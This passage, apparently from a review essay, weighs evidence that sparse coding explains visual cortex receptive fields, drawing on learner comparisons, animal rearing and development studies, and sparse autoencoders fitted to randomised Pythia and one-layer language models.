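One of these was independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. In 1997 Bell and Sejnowski reported that the independent components of natural scenes are edge filters. This form of ICA has no explicit sparsity penalty, but independence and sparsity are closely related when the underlying causes are sparse. A sparse variable is usually near zero and occasionally large, which gives its distribution long tails. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve, is a common measure of these tails. If two independent causes each have an excess kurtosis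 of 3, an equal mixture of them has an excess kurtosis of only 1.5. Undoing the mixture therefore makes the outputs both more independent and sparser.

### Different learners, similar filters

In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity* (2011), Saxe, Bhand and colleagues compared five learners: ICA, a sparse autoencoder, sparse coding, K-means clustering and a restricted Boltzmann machine (a probabilistic network with hidden on-off units). They trained about 60,000 models on ten outdoor photographs from Olshausen and Field's work, varying the settings, the sampled data and the initial weights. They compared the best version of each learner with recordings from macaque V1. All five learned localised, bandpass filters over a broad range of settings. All five also roughly reproduced the distributions of frequency bandwidth, orientation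 tuning, length and aspect ratio, but none reproduced the distribution of preferred frequencies.

The same learners also gave similar results for hearing and touch. On a mixture of speech and natural sounds, they matched several properties of auditory neurons but did not match how those neurons respond to changes over time. For touch, volunteers wearing latex gloves grasped objects dusted with white powder, and photographs of the gloves recorded where each object had touched them. From 1,248 grasps, the learners developed receptive fields that mostly covered a single finger, like those of neurons in the relevant cortical area. All five learners gave qualitatively similar results in every setting.

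Two features of this study limit what the agreement between its learners and the neural data can show. Saxe and colleagues chose learners that produce sparse representations and were already known, at least roughly, to produce oriented filters from natural images, so agreement on orientation was partly built in. They also tuned each learner to fit the neural data, and pointed out that they therefore could not assess whether the resulting codes were efficient. A learner might describe how receptive fields develop without producing an efficient code.

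K-means is the most surprising member of the group because it has no term for independence and no weighted sum of patterns. It sorts patches into clusters and stores the average of each. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, applied it to small colour photographs alongside sparse autoencoders, sparse Boltzmann machines and Gaussian mixtures, another clustering method. The important step was whitening, which removes the correlations between pixels and gives every direction in the data the same variance. Clustering produced sharply localised filters very similar to those of the other learners on whitened patches, but not on raw ones. *K-means recovers ICA filters when independent components are sparse* (2014) later gave a theoretical reason for the similarity between k-means and ICA filters.

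Coates and colleagues also measured how accurately a simple classifier could recognise objects from each set of features. With 1,600 features on the CIFAR-10 image set, accuracy was 73.4% for the sparse autoencoder and 72.4% for the sparse Boltzmann machine. K-means reached 68.6% when each patch activated only its nearest cluster, but 77.9% when a patch activated every cluster that was closer than average, in proportion to how much closer it was. Both K-means versions used the same kind of learned filters, so the nine-point gap came from how they converted a patch into activity, which can differ considerably even between systems with matching filters.

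Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, explained why so many learners agree. In a Hebbian rule, a connection changes according to the activity of the neurons at both ends. If a neuron with input $x$ and connection weights $w$ responds with $y = g(w^{\top}x)$, and the weights change in proportion to $x\,h(y)$, then

$$\Delta w \propto x\, f(w^{\top}x), \qquad f(u) = h(g(u)).$$

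Only the combined function $f$ matters. Sparse coding with one neuron turns out to be a special case. Its reconstruction error is $\tfrac12\lVert x - wy\rVert^2$, and reducing this by gradient descent gives

$$\Delta w \propto (x - wy)\,y = xy - wy^2 .$$

The term $-wy^2$ only rescales the weights, so $xy = x\,g(w^{\top}x)$ determines the shape of the receptive field. The sparsity cost affects this shape only through $g$. ICA has the same form, but with a linear response and a nonlinear learning rule instead of the reverse. Several models of synaptic plasticity that don't involve efficient coding also fit the formula.

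A rule of this kind adjusts the weights $w$ to maximise the average of $F(w^{\top}x)$, where $F$ is the integral of $f$. Take $f(u) = u^3$, which gives $F(u) = u^4/4$, and compare two filters whose outputs both have variance 1. One always returns $+1$ or $-1$, and the other returns about $\pm 3.16$ on a tenth of inputs and zero otherwise. The average of $u^4$ is 1 for the first filter and 10 for the second, so the rule strongly favours the filter with rare, large responses. Localised edge filters respond this way to natural images. A linear rule has $F(u) = u^2/2$, which has the same average for both filters, so it can't distinguish them once the input is white.

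Brito and Gerstner tried ten functions $f$ and the negative of each. Seven produced localised, oriented filters, including functions from sparse coding, ICA and models of real synapses. Reversing the sign of any of these seven produced random-looking patterns. The remaining three, one linear and two symmetric, produced no oriented filters. A single neuron was enough to form an oriented filter, so neither a large dictionary nor competition between neurons is necessary.

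This is stronger evidence than a comparison of learners chosen for their success, because it also identifies learners that fail. Photographs produce edge filters under a broad class of methods that favour rare, large responses, but not under every method, and we can't tell from a simple cell's orientation which method in that class produced it. The learned filters also depend on how the images are prepared. When Brito and Gerstner preprocessed images with the filter from the original sparse-coding work, which doesn't whiten them completely, small networks learned patterns that extended over most of the patch, much like principal components. Networks of 1,000 neurons still learned some localised filters, because inhibition between neurons pushed them towards different patterns.

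### Shapes and selectivity

The full range of receptive-field shapes might separate the accounts even if orientation can't. Researchers usually describe a simple cell's receptive field with a Gabor function, a set of parallel stripes that fades out under a bell-shaped envelope. Multiplying the envelope's width and length each by the frequency of the stripes gives two numbers that describe the field's shape regardless of its size. For example, an envelope 2 pixels wide with stripes that repeat every 4 pixels gives 0.5, and several stripes are visible. If the stripes repeat every 16 pixels, the result is 0.125 and the field looks like a single blob.

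Macaque V1 contains many such blobs, but none of Saxe and colleagues' five learners produced them. Rehn and Sommer had already developed a version of sparse coding that did produce them. Their model limited the number of active units directly, whereas the original limited the overall amount of activity. According to *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011), Rehn and Sommer's model learned blobs, Gabor-like filters and long edge detectors that agreed quantitatively with recordings.

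Zylberberg and colleagues then obtained the same three classes from a more realistic network. In earlier sparse-coding models, changing each connection during learning required information about many distant neurons. Their network had 1,536 spiking units, six for each pixel, and each connection changed only according to the activity at its two ends. Inhibition between units kept their activity uncorrelated, and each unit adjusted its threshold to keep its firing rate low. The shapes of 299 model receptive fields covered the range of shapes found in 116 macaque receptive fields.

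This comparison is more demanding than one based on orientation alone, since it rules out the versions that produce no blobs. But the analysis left out more than half of the 250 fields in the macaque data set because the Gabor fit did not work for them. It is also easier for a model to cover the range of shapes than to match how common each shape is. Brito and Gerstner add that shape depends more on network size and image preparation than on the choice of $f$. A model may therefore fail to produce blobs because it has the wrong number of units, even if its principle is right. Zylberberg and colleagues mention that the older kind of sparsity penalty can also produce the same variety of shapes, at least qualitatively, when there are four times as many units as pixels.

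A neuron's response to mixed stimuli offers a different kind of test. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, compared sparse coding with linear and sparse autoencoders. All learned Gabor-like filters, but only in sparse coding did the units compete. Each unit there has an internal state $u_k$ that changes according to

$$\tau\,\dot u_k = b_k - \sum_{n\neq k} G_{kn}\,a_n - u_k, \qquad a_k = \max(0,\ u_k - \lambda),$$

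where $b_k$ is the match between the input and the unit's own filter, $a_k$ is its output, and $G_{kn}$ is the overlap between two filters. A unit therefore receives more inhibition from units with similar filters.

Two units with filters $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, which overlap by 0.6, are enough to show the effect when $\lambda = 0.1$. For the input $(1, 0)$, a feedforward network, in which each unit applies its threshold independently, returns 0.9 and 0.5. With competition, the outputs settle at 0.9 and 0 because the first unit suppresses the second. If the input changes to $(1, 0.5)$, the first feedforward unit still returns 0.9 because the change is perpendicular to its filter. With competition, the second unit also becomes active, and both settle at 0.56. Competition makes the first unit more selective, since its response now falls when the input departs from its preferred pattern.

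Paiton and colleagues described this difference geometrically. The inputs that produce a given response from a feedforward unit form a flat surface, whatever the unit's threshold function, while those for a competing unit form a curved one. They measured 100 units in 600 planes each and found outward curvature in nearly all the planes relevant to the data, with more curvature when there were more units per pixel. A sparse autoencoder with a ReLU encoder counts as a feedforward network here. In the TopK variant, a stronger latent can displace a weaker one, but the latents that remain active keep their original strengths.

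Curved response surfaces are better evidence for sparse coding than oriented filters are, because a large class of rival models can't produce them. Paiton and colleagues cite experiments on neurons that link such curvature to selectivity, and V1 has many inhibitory connections between its neurons. But other interactions can also produce curvature, such as divisive normalisation, in which each neuron's response is divided by the activity of its neighbours.

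### How much oriented filters save

If simple cells are oriented because orientation reduces redundancy, as efficient coding proposes, then oriented filters should reduce it by a worthwhile amount. The shape of the filters can't test this. Olshausen and Field reported that the average entropy of their weights fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits during training, but that drop is relative to the random functions they started with. The more relevant comparison is with methods that remove only pairwise correlations and produce no oriented filters.

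Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, compared ICA with principal component analysis. They found that the extra gain from ICA was small, whereas earlier estimates had ranged from insignificant to more than 100%. Brito and Gerstner likewise note that sparse coding and ICA sometimes do only marginally better than simpler models on the measures they are designed to optimise.

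An optimisation procedure moves towards the best solution even if the next best is almost as good, so it can produce the same oriented filters every time even if they improve coding only slightly. Evolution and development face other constraints, such as wiring and energy, which could easily outweigh so small an improvement. This is a serious problem for the view that V1 cells are oriented in order to compress images. It is less serious for Barlow's later view that the code's purpose is to make structure explicit, because a code can do that without saving many bits.

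### When a match is evidence

The dispute comes down to how probable the match would be under each explanation. For a proposed mechanism $M$ and a rival $R$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(M\mid \text{match})}{P(R\mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match}\mid M)}{P(\text{match}\mid R)}\times\frac{P(M)}{P(R)} .$$

Suppose sparse coding and a rival explanation are equally plausible and are the only two candidates. If sparse coding would produce oriented filters with probability 0.95 and the rival would do so with probability 0.90, finding oriented filters raises the probability of sparse coding only from 50% to 51%. Finding a property that sparse coding would produce with probability 0.8 and the rival with probability 0.2 would raise it to 80%, even though sparse coding is less likely to produce that property than oriented filters.

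A match between a learned code and a system is evidence for a mechanism only to the extent that rival learners, given the same data, would have failed to produce it. Oriented filters are therefore strong evidence against principal component analysis, but they barely help to choose between sparse coding, ICA, K-means and a suitable Hebbian rule, which all produce them. Finding more neurons with oriented fields would not change that, however closely those fields resembled the learned filters. All of these methods also learn from images, so comparing them cannot test whether the cortex's oriented fields come from random wiring. Only experiments on animals can test that.

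## What animal experiments showed about efficient coding

An animal's edge detectors would match filters learned from photographs equally well whether it was born with them or acquired them through visual experience, because its ancestors evolved among similar scenes. The two explanations predict different results only when an animal grows up seeing something unusual. If its cortex learns from what it sees, its receptive fields should change as a learning algorithm's filters do when trained on the same input, whereas they should stay the same if its wiring is fixed at birth.

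### Rearing animals with altered vision

Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, made this comparison for cats, using recordings that other laboratories had published over several decades. They started with 18 stereo photographs, which give each eye a slightly different view. For each rearing condition, they cut 100,000 pairs of patches from the photographs and filtered them to imitate what the animals had seen. They then fitted ICA, K-means and a product of experts, a relative of ICA that can have more units than the input has dimensions. The table gives the results for the product of experts. A monocular cell or unit responds only, or almost only, to one eye.

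| Rearing | Recordings from cats | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes of one orientation | More cells prefer that orientation | Same |
| Horizontal stripes in one eye, vertical in the other | Fewer binocular cells; each eye's cells prefer the orientation it saw | Same, with 31% of units monocular against 17% normally |
| One eye covered | Almost no response to the covered eye | No unit responds more to the covered eye |
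| Eyes covered in turn | 91% of cells monocular in one study, 55% in another | 89% monocular |
| One eye covered most of the time | Both eyes recover, but depth perception is poor | Both eyes recover, with fewer strongly binocular units |
| Misaligned eyes | About 80% of cells monocular | 2% of units respond about equally to both eyes |

The last row shows why a sparse code would change in this way. Normally both eyes see the same object, so a binocular unit responds to a single cause. Misaligned eyes see different parts of the scene, so a binocular unit would mix two nearly independent signals. That would make its output less sparse, so the learner assigns separate units to each eye.

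In all six conditions, the model changed in the same direction as the animal recordings. The sizes of the changes are harder to compare because they varied between experiments. After stripe rearing, for example, one group found 60% more cortex devoted to the exposed orientation, while another found three to six times the normal representation. In the model, the size of the effect depended on how strongly the researchers filtered the images.

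The three learners also gave similar results in almost every condition, so the data could not show which one the cortex resembles. The exception was when one eye was partly covered. ICA then recovered less of the response to that eye, perhaps because it had half as many units.

The recordings are good evidence that visual input shapes receptive fields. *Sensitivity Profile for Orientation Selectivity in the Visual Cortex of Goggle-Reared Mice* (Yoshida, Ozawa and Tanaka, 2012) reports the same in mice that wore goggles showing only vertical contours. After a week, more neurons responded best to vertical and fewer to other orientations. If neurons for unseen orientations had just stopped responding, the number that responded best to vertical would not have increased.

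Evidence for sparseness in particular is weaker, since a learning rule that responds only to correlations between inputs might produce many of the same changes. Hunt and colleagues therefore proposed rearing animals mainly on visual noise without such correlations. Each pixel would vary independently, with values drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, so that most pixels are near the average and a few are extreme. The sparsest description of this noise has one unit per pixel, and the models trained on it learned tiny spots without orientation. They still learned spots when half the training images were natural scenes. Noise with a bell-shaped or uniform distribution, matched in mean and variance, had much weaker effects. None of the three kinds of noise has pairwise correlations, so a learner that used only correlations could not distinguish them.

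In *Development of cortical orientation selectivity in the absence of visual experience*, Ohshiro, Hussain and Weliky (2011) had already concluded from a related experiment that orientation selectivity can mature without any experience of contours, which contradicts models that need lines in the input. Hunt and colleagues replied that the spots in that study were much sparser than natural scenes, and that their models predict little effect from such stimuli. They may be right, but an experiment with the proposed noise would test their models much better than explaining a known result does.

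### Structure that exists before vision

Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their models "favor nurture at the expense of nature". In both stripe conditions, they had to leave 10% of the images unfiltered because oriented filters largely collapsed otherwise. They suggest that these unfiltered images might stand in for structure that a real cortex has before the eyes open.

*Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence on the development* (Roy, Christie and colleagues, 2018), a review, reports that neurons in cats and ferrets are already selective for orientation when the eyes open, about one week after birth in cats and one month in ferrets. Ferrets develop this selectivity even if they live in darkness from before the age at which light through closed eyelids can drive the cortex. Vision strengthens orientation selectivity but is not needed to start it. Miller and colleagues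 (1999) concluded that experiments on later visual experience have no bearing on how activity first establishes orientation selectivity. On this view, the altered-rearing studies show that a sparse code can predict how input modifies a receptive field, but they do not explain how the receptive field originates.

Selectivity for the direction of motion, by contrast, is absent when a ferret's eyes open, and *The development of direction selectivity in ferret visual cortex* (2006) reports that it never appeared in animals reared in darkness. Three to six hours of watching moving stimuli can produce it. Roy and colleagues distinguish instructive experience, which determines what a neuron comes to prefer, from permissive experience, which only allows a process with a predetermined outcome to finish. When ferrets watched motion in a single direction, neurons with a slight initial bias towards it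 became strongly selective, but neurons biased the opposite way did not switch. Stimulating the cortex directly with light, in no particular pattern, also produced direction selectivity within hours. Both results favour a largely permissive role for experience.

The effect of experience on selectivity may depend on age. In *An early phase of instructive plasticity before the typical onset*, all four ferrets whose eyes the researchers opened early became more selective for an artificial training pattern. Ferrets with more mature orientation selectivity were less likely to show this change. An experiment that starts a few days too late can therefore miss this kind of learning.

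Structure present before vision could still be learned, because the developing brain generates its own activity. In *Adaptation of spontaneous activity in the developing visual cortex*, Wosniack, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of this activity in the mouse cortex before the eyes open. Local events begin in the retina, while global events begin in the cortex and activate at least 80% of neurons. In their model, the local events narrowed each neuron's inputs to a small neighbourhood through a Hebbian rule. A sparse code might likewise be learned from retinal waves, which share some statistics with natural scenes.

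Yet *Neuronal activity is not required for the initial formation and maturation* (2015) reports that orientation selectivity formed even in cortical neurons that the researchers had genetically silenced throughout development. Spontaneous activity mattered only for later changes. This result is the most direct evidence against learning as the origin of orientation selectivity, at least in those neurons. A more recent paper, *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map*, describes the cortical evidence as conflicting, because abolishing both spontaneous and visual activity does impair the adult orientation map.

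Seeing natural scenes may have a clearer effect on how cortical neurons respond to the area around their receptive fields than on the receptive fields themselves. *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes* describes mice reared in darkness for about five weeks. Their receptive fields were of normal size, and stimulating the surrounding area still suppressed responses and made them more selective. But unlike in normally reared adults, the effect was the same whether the surround showed a natural scene or a phase-scrambled version of it.

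### Whether activity becomes sparser with age

Altered-rearing experiments test which receptive fields develop. Another approach is to measure sparseness itself. If the cortex learns to represent scenes with as little activity as possible, its activity should become sparser as it learns.

Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, tested this with a measure that compares the average firing rate with the average squared rate. For $N$ neurons with rates $r_i$ it is

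$$S = \frac{1 - \big(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i\big)^2 \Big/ \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i^2}{1 - 1/N}.$$

The sparseness measure equals 0 when all neurons fire equally and 1 when only one fires. For example, four neurons with rates of 4, 2, 2 and 2 have a sparseness of 0.14. Population sparseness is this measure calculated across neurons at one moment, and lifetime sparseness is the same measure calculated across moments for one neuron. The researchers also measured the share of neurons whose activity was below a threshold.

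Berkes and colleagues first trained a sparse-coding model on natural images and confirmed that all three measures of sparseness rose during learning. They then recorded from V1 with 16 electrodes in 15 awake ferrets, aged 29 to 151 days, using the trailer for *The Matrix* as the natural film. In the ferrets, all three fell with age, with rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79. Neurons also became less independent of one another, contrary to what redundancy reduction would suggest.

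A second experiment examined competition between units. In the model, weakening the connections that produce this competition made activity less sparse. The anaesthetic isoflurane is thought to disrupt such connections in the cortex while leaving most of the visual input intact, but in three rats, activity became more sparse under anaesthesia.

The anaesthetic did more than remove background firing, because the threshold measure also rose, and subtracting the same amount from every rate doesn't affect that measure. The score alone could not have shown this, since subtracting 2 from each rate in the example above leaves 2, 0, 0 and 0 and raises the score from 0.14 to 1. The assumption about what isoflurane does is weaker, since the drug changes much more than the connections in the model.

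Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) replied directly to the developmental result in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*. A model's objective determines how sparse its activity is after learning, but the researcher chooses how sparse it is at the start. Zylberberg and DeWeese ran their own spiking network twice, changing only the initial thresholds and the initial inhibition between units. When both started high, activity was very sparse at first and became less so, and when both started lower, activity became sparser. Both runs ended with similar sparseness, and their receptive fields matched 250 macaque receptive fields equally well.

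Activity also became less sparse during learning in Olshausen and Field's original program when its patterns started out small. To see why, suppose an image contains two perpendicular patterns at strengths 1 and 0.4, and the loss is the squared error plus 0.2 times the total activity. If the network's own patterns have length $g$, a unit switches on only when $g$ times the strength of its pattern in the image exceeds 0.1. At $g = 0.2$ the products are 0.2 and 0.08, so only one unit is active. At $g = 1$ they are 1 and 0.4, so both units are active. Activity therefore becomes less sparse as learning lengthens the patterns, even though the objective still penalises activity.

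This reply rebuts the claim that falling sparseness refutes sparse coding, but it also means that rising sparseness would not have strongly supported it. The reply also requires activity to be sparser in the immature cortex than in the mature one, and other recordings show the opposite. In *The development of cortical circuits for motion discrimination*, Smith, Sederberg and colleagues (2015) imaged ferret neurons and found that a high density of cells was active at eye-opening and that responses became increasingly sparse over the next three weeks. Fluctuations shared between neurons also declined, whereas Berkes and colleagues had found growing dependence.

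The two studies used different methods and compared different ages, so their results are not exact opposites. Smith and colleagues imaged responses to moving gratings over a few weeks. Berkes and colleagues used films and electrodes that combined the spikes of several neighbouring cells, and the significant differences they found were between ferrets at eye-opening and those nearly three months old or older. Sparseness might therefore rise at first and fall later. The developmental results are only weak evidence against a sparse code in the adult cortex. The anaesthesia result remains unexplained, and Zylberberg and DeWeese accept that it may be another problem for sparse coding.

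### Orientation selectivity from random wiring

Barlow's "uninteresting possibility" was that relays are accidents of development. A modern counterpart is the idea that neurons become selective for orientation because their inputs are random. Signals from the retina reach V1 through the thalamus, where ON cells respond to light spots and OFF cells to dark ones. A V1 neuron that samples a limited number of these cells at random will usually get a lopsided arrangement of inputs, so it will respond more strongly to stripes at some orientations than at others.

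Pattadkal, Mato and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Orientation Selectivity from Random Networks in Mouse Visual Cortex*, built a large spiking network on this principle, without training it on images. In earlier models of this kind, selectivity faded as each neuron received more inputs, because the part of the input that is the same for every orientation came to dominate. In the new model, strong excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, which removes most of that common part, so selectivity stayed about the same whether neurons had 25 inputs or 100.

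The model also makes a prediction that a tidy edge detector does not: a neuron's preferred orientation should change with spatial frequency, the number of stripes per degree of the visual field. Four inputs are enough to see why. Put one ON cell at $(3, 0)$ and another at $(0, 1)$, with an OFF cell opposite each, at $(-3, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$. Let $\theta$ be the angle of the direction across the stripes, and let $q$ be $2\pi$ divided by their spacing. As the stripes drift past, the combined input oscillates with amplitude

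$$A = 2\,\big|\sin(3q\cos\theta) + \sin(q\sin\theta)\big| .$$

$A$ is largest at a $\theta$ of about 20° when the stripes are 40 units apart, and at about 71° when they are 4 units apart. The wiring is the same in both cases, but a different pair of inputs has more influence on the preferred angle at each spacing.

To test the prediction, the researchers imaged calcium signals in 606 mouse neurons and recorded electrically from inside 38. Many neurons, but not all, preferred different orientations at different spatial frequencies. In the model, the correlation between preferred orientations was 0.71 for 0.04 and 0.03 cycles per degree, and zero for 0.04 and 0.01. The corresponding drop in the imaged neurons was 0.46. Limiting the model's records to 20 seconds reduced its drop to about 0.58, so the shorter recordings in animals explain part of the difference. Halving the frequency from 0.04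 to 0.02 changed the preferred orientation by an average of 30° in the model, 30° in the electrical recordings and 22° in the imaging.

This is a demanding test, because the researchers derived a specific and unusual property before measuring it. The result is evidence against the idea that every mouse neuron has a neat, Gabor-like arrangement of inputs. It is weaker evidence about learned codes, because the comparison did not include a sparse code trained on images, which might also contain irregular filters. Random initial wiring also doesn't rule out later learning, as the goggle-reared mice show. The account may apply only to some species, since in cats and monkeys a neuron's preferred orientation stays much the same across spatial frequencies.

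### The layout of the retina

Cats, ferrets and monkeys also differ from mice in having an orientation map, in which neurons' preferred orientations change smoothly across the cortex except at points called pinwheels, where all orientations meet. Soodak proposed that this map originates in the retina, and Ringach and Paik later developed the idea. If a cortical neuron samples the few retinal cells nearest its position, one ON cell and one OFF cell will often dominate its input, and the line between them sets its preferred orientation. The arrangement of cells in the retina would then determine the whole map without any learning.

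*Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture* (Schottdorf, Keil and colleagues, 2015) tested this using maps from ferrets, cats, tree shrews and galagos (small primates). The four species averaged between 3.08 and 3.24 pinwheels in a square whose side is the typical distance between regions with the same preference. For a perfectly hexagonal retina, the wiring model predicts $2\sqrt3$, or about 3.46, and strong disorder in the positions of retinal cells raises the number further. Even with the most realistic retinal layouts available, the model's count stayed well above the measured values. A rival model, in which cortical neurons adjust their preferences through long-range interactions, predicts $\pi$, or about 3.14.

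These results are strong evidence that the retinal account does not fully explain the map, but they don't test whether random inputs can make a single neuron selective. Mice have no such map, so the model of Pattadkal and colleagues is unaffected. Ferrets reared in darkness had a pinwheel density of 3.30, only slightly above the four species' averages and within the margin of error for cats, so the rival model's success does not show that the map is adapted to natural scenes. If the cortex organises its map by some form of optimisation, that process can produce a nearly normal pinwheel density without visual experience.

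Wiring and learning may also work in sequence. In *A model for the origin and development of visual orientation selectivity*, the retinal layout gives each neuron its initial orientation preference, and Hebbian learning from waves of spontaneous activity then strengthens it. This would explain why ferret maps keep the same shape for weeks while weak responses grow stronger. The model does not yet explain why widely separated patches of ferret cortex are active together before the eyes open and later prefer similar orientations.

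## Dictionaries fitted to randomised and untrained models

Random wiring is easier to test in an artificial network than in an animal, because a researcher can replace all the learned weights with random numbers, run the same text through the network and repeat the analysis. Anything the analysis still finds can't come from what the network learned.

Researchers used this test on other interpretability methods before applying it to sparse dictionaries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied the test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a model's prediction. The maps could still look plausible after the model's weights were randomised. Around the same time, other groups trained probes on the outputs of random text encoders and recovered linguistic information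 with surprisingly high accuracy.

The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, found places in the salmon's brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotions in the photographs. At a 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on noise give about 500 false positives. Correcting for the number of tests removed the false positives in the salmon, but it wouldn't help with a random network, because the information that a probe finds there is really present.

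### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues ran an early version of the test on sparse autoencoders. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer, which preserved the distribution of individual weights but destroyed their arrangement. Many latents in the dictionary fitted to this shuffled model responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or code, and the researchers could not make much sense of these. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

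The ranking reversed under automated scoring, in which Anthropic's language model Claude described the latents and took the simulation test. The median correlation was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one.

The reason was single-token latents, which Bricken and colleagues defined as latents for which the same token had the highest activation in all 20 of the strongest examples. The shuffled model had more of these latents, and they responded more consistently to the same token even when only weakly active. Such latents are trivial to describe, so they score very well. Among the other latents, the trained model's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which did about as well as individual neurons.

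The trained model also scored better on two other measures, partly because of how they were designed. In one, Claude used a latent's explanation to judge which tokens the latent would make more likely to come next. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's latents, 53% for its neurons and 50% (chance) for the shuffled model's latents. In a shuffled model, the weights that detect a pattern have no relation to the weights that act on it, so every latent should score at about chance. In the other, a human annotator preferred the trained model's latents, but the scoring rubric gave points for sensible effects on the output, which the shuffled model's latents could not have.

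### Pythia models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a much larger scale. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted dictionaries to four versions of each model and to a noise control.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
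| Fully randomised | Random, matched in the same way | Random, matched in the same way |
| Untrained | Initial values | Initial values |
| Noise control | New random numbers each time a token occurs | Trained |

In the noise control, a word has a different embedding every time it occurs, so the activations contain no information about which words are in the text. Descriptions of latents should therefore do no better than chance. If they did better, the language model scoring them would have to be succeeding in some other way.

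Heap and colleagues fitted the dictionaries, which were TopK autoencoders, on 100 million tokens. Each had 64 latents for each dimension of the residual stream, with 32 latents active at a time. They covered every layer of the smaller models and every fourth layer of the largest. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was used to describe 100 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary and to run the fuzzing test. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct marking gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so chance is 0.5.

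The trained and randomised models scored much closer to each other than to the noise control. Their curves nearly overlapped in the largest models and were further apart in the smallest. Detection scores were similarly close. The results held when Heap and colleagues fitted dictionaries for two of the models on ten times as much text, and when they varied the size and sparsity of the dictionaries for Pythia-160M.

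A sample of 100 latents is too small to reveal slight differences. If the scores of individual latents had a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, the average of 100 would have a standard error of 0.015, and a gap of 0.02 between two models could easily be due to chance. The sample is large enough to show that randomising the weights lowers the scores far less than randomising the embeddings does.

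Reconstruction measures such as explained variance were also broadly similar for the trained and randomised models. The models with matched random weights resembled the trained ones more than the untrained models did, particularly in the total strength of their latents. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because training changes the overall scale of the weights, and their randomisation kept the trained scale. Loss recovered can't usefully compare trained and random models, because a random model predicts the next token very badly whether or not a reconstruction replaces its activations.

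The auto-interpretability score was also insensitive to some differences between dictionaries. Heap and colleagues fitted deliberately limited dictionaries to Pythia-1B, with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time. Their explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse than those of the standard dictionaries, but their auto-interpretability scores were similar. The score does respond to some defects. When dictionaries were fitted to the same model on only a million tokens, their scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and much lower in later ones.

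Heap and colleagues suggest that many latents reflect the statistics of text and the model's architecture rather than learned computation. They claim that high average scores "do not necessarily indicate the existence of interesting underlying features", but explicitly do not claim that dictionaries capture nothing more from trained transformers than from random ones. The results support the narrower claim about average scores well. They are much weaker evidence about any particular latent in a trained model, because two dictionaries with the same average score can contain very different latents.

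### Token entropy

The dictionaries did in fact contain different latents. To show this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over the vocabulary. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, its token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A latent that responds only to the token "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

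In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties of the text. In randomised models, entropy was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth. Published examples from Pythia-6.9B illustrate the difference. In the model with random weights and trained embeddings, a latent at layer 12 responded to "small" and one at layer 24 to "tasks". In the untrained model, a latent at layer 16 responded to "Fest", as in "Comic Fest". In the trained model, a latent at layer 8 responded to "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

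A token remains easy to read after 24 random layers partly because its original embedding stays in the residual stream. What a random MLP adds is also specific to the token, because the MLP is a fixed function that returns the same output for the same embedding. Only attention brings in information from other words, which vary from one occurrence to the next.

Entropy cannot replace the auto-interpretability score, because the noise control had consistently high entropy without any meaningful latents. The two measures are more useful together, and Heap and colleagues plotted both for each sampled latent of Pythia-6.9B. In the noise control, entropy was high and scores were low. In the randomised models, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and high scores. These latents respond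 to many different tokens but still fit a single description, so they are the study's best candidates for something the model learned.

Low entropy doesn't show that a latent came from the data alone. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical text. Each of these latents has an entropy near zero, even though the model must use the surrounding words to tell the contexts apart. In their smallest dictionary, some tokens had a single latent that responded to every occurrence. One latent responded to any word beginning with the token "P". Larger dictionaries split it into latents for different contexts, with different effects on the output, so the smallest dictionary had merged distinctions that the model made.

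The descriptions can also be wrong. At layer 20 of the fully randomised Pythia-6.9B, a latent responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model used to describe latents labelled it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Anyone who read only that description would think the latent represented an abstract concept rather than a string of letters.

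### Whether random layers preserve or create sparse structure

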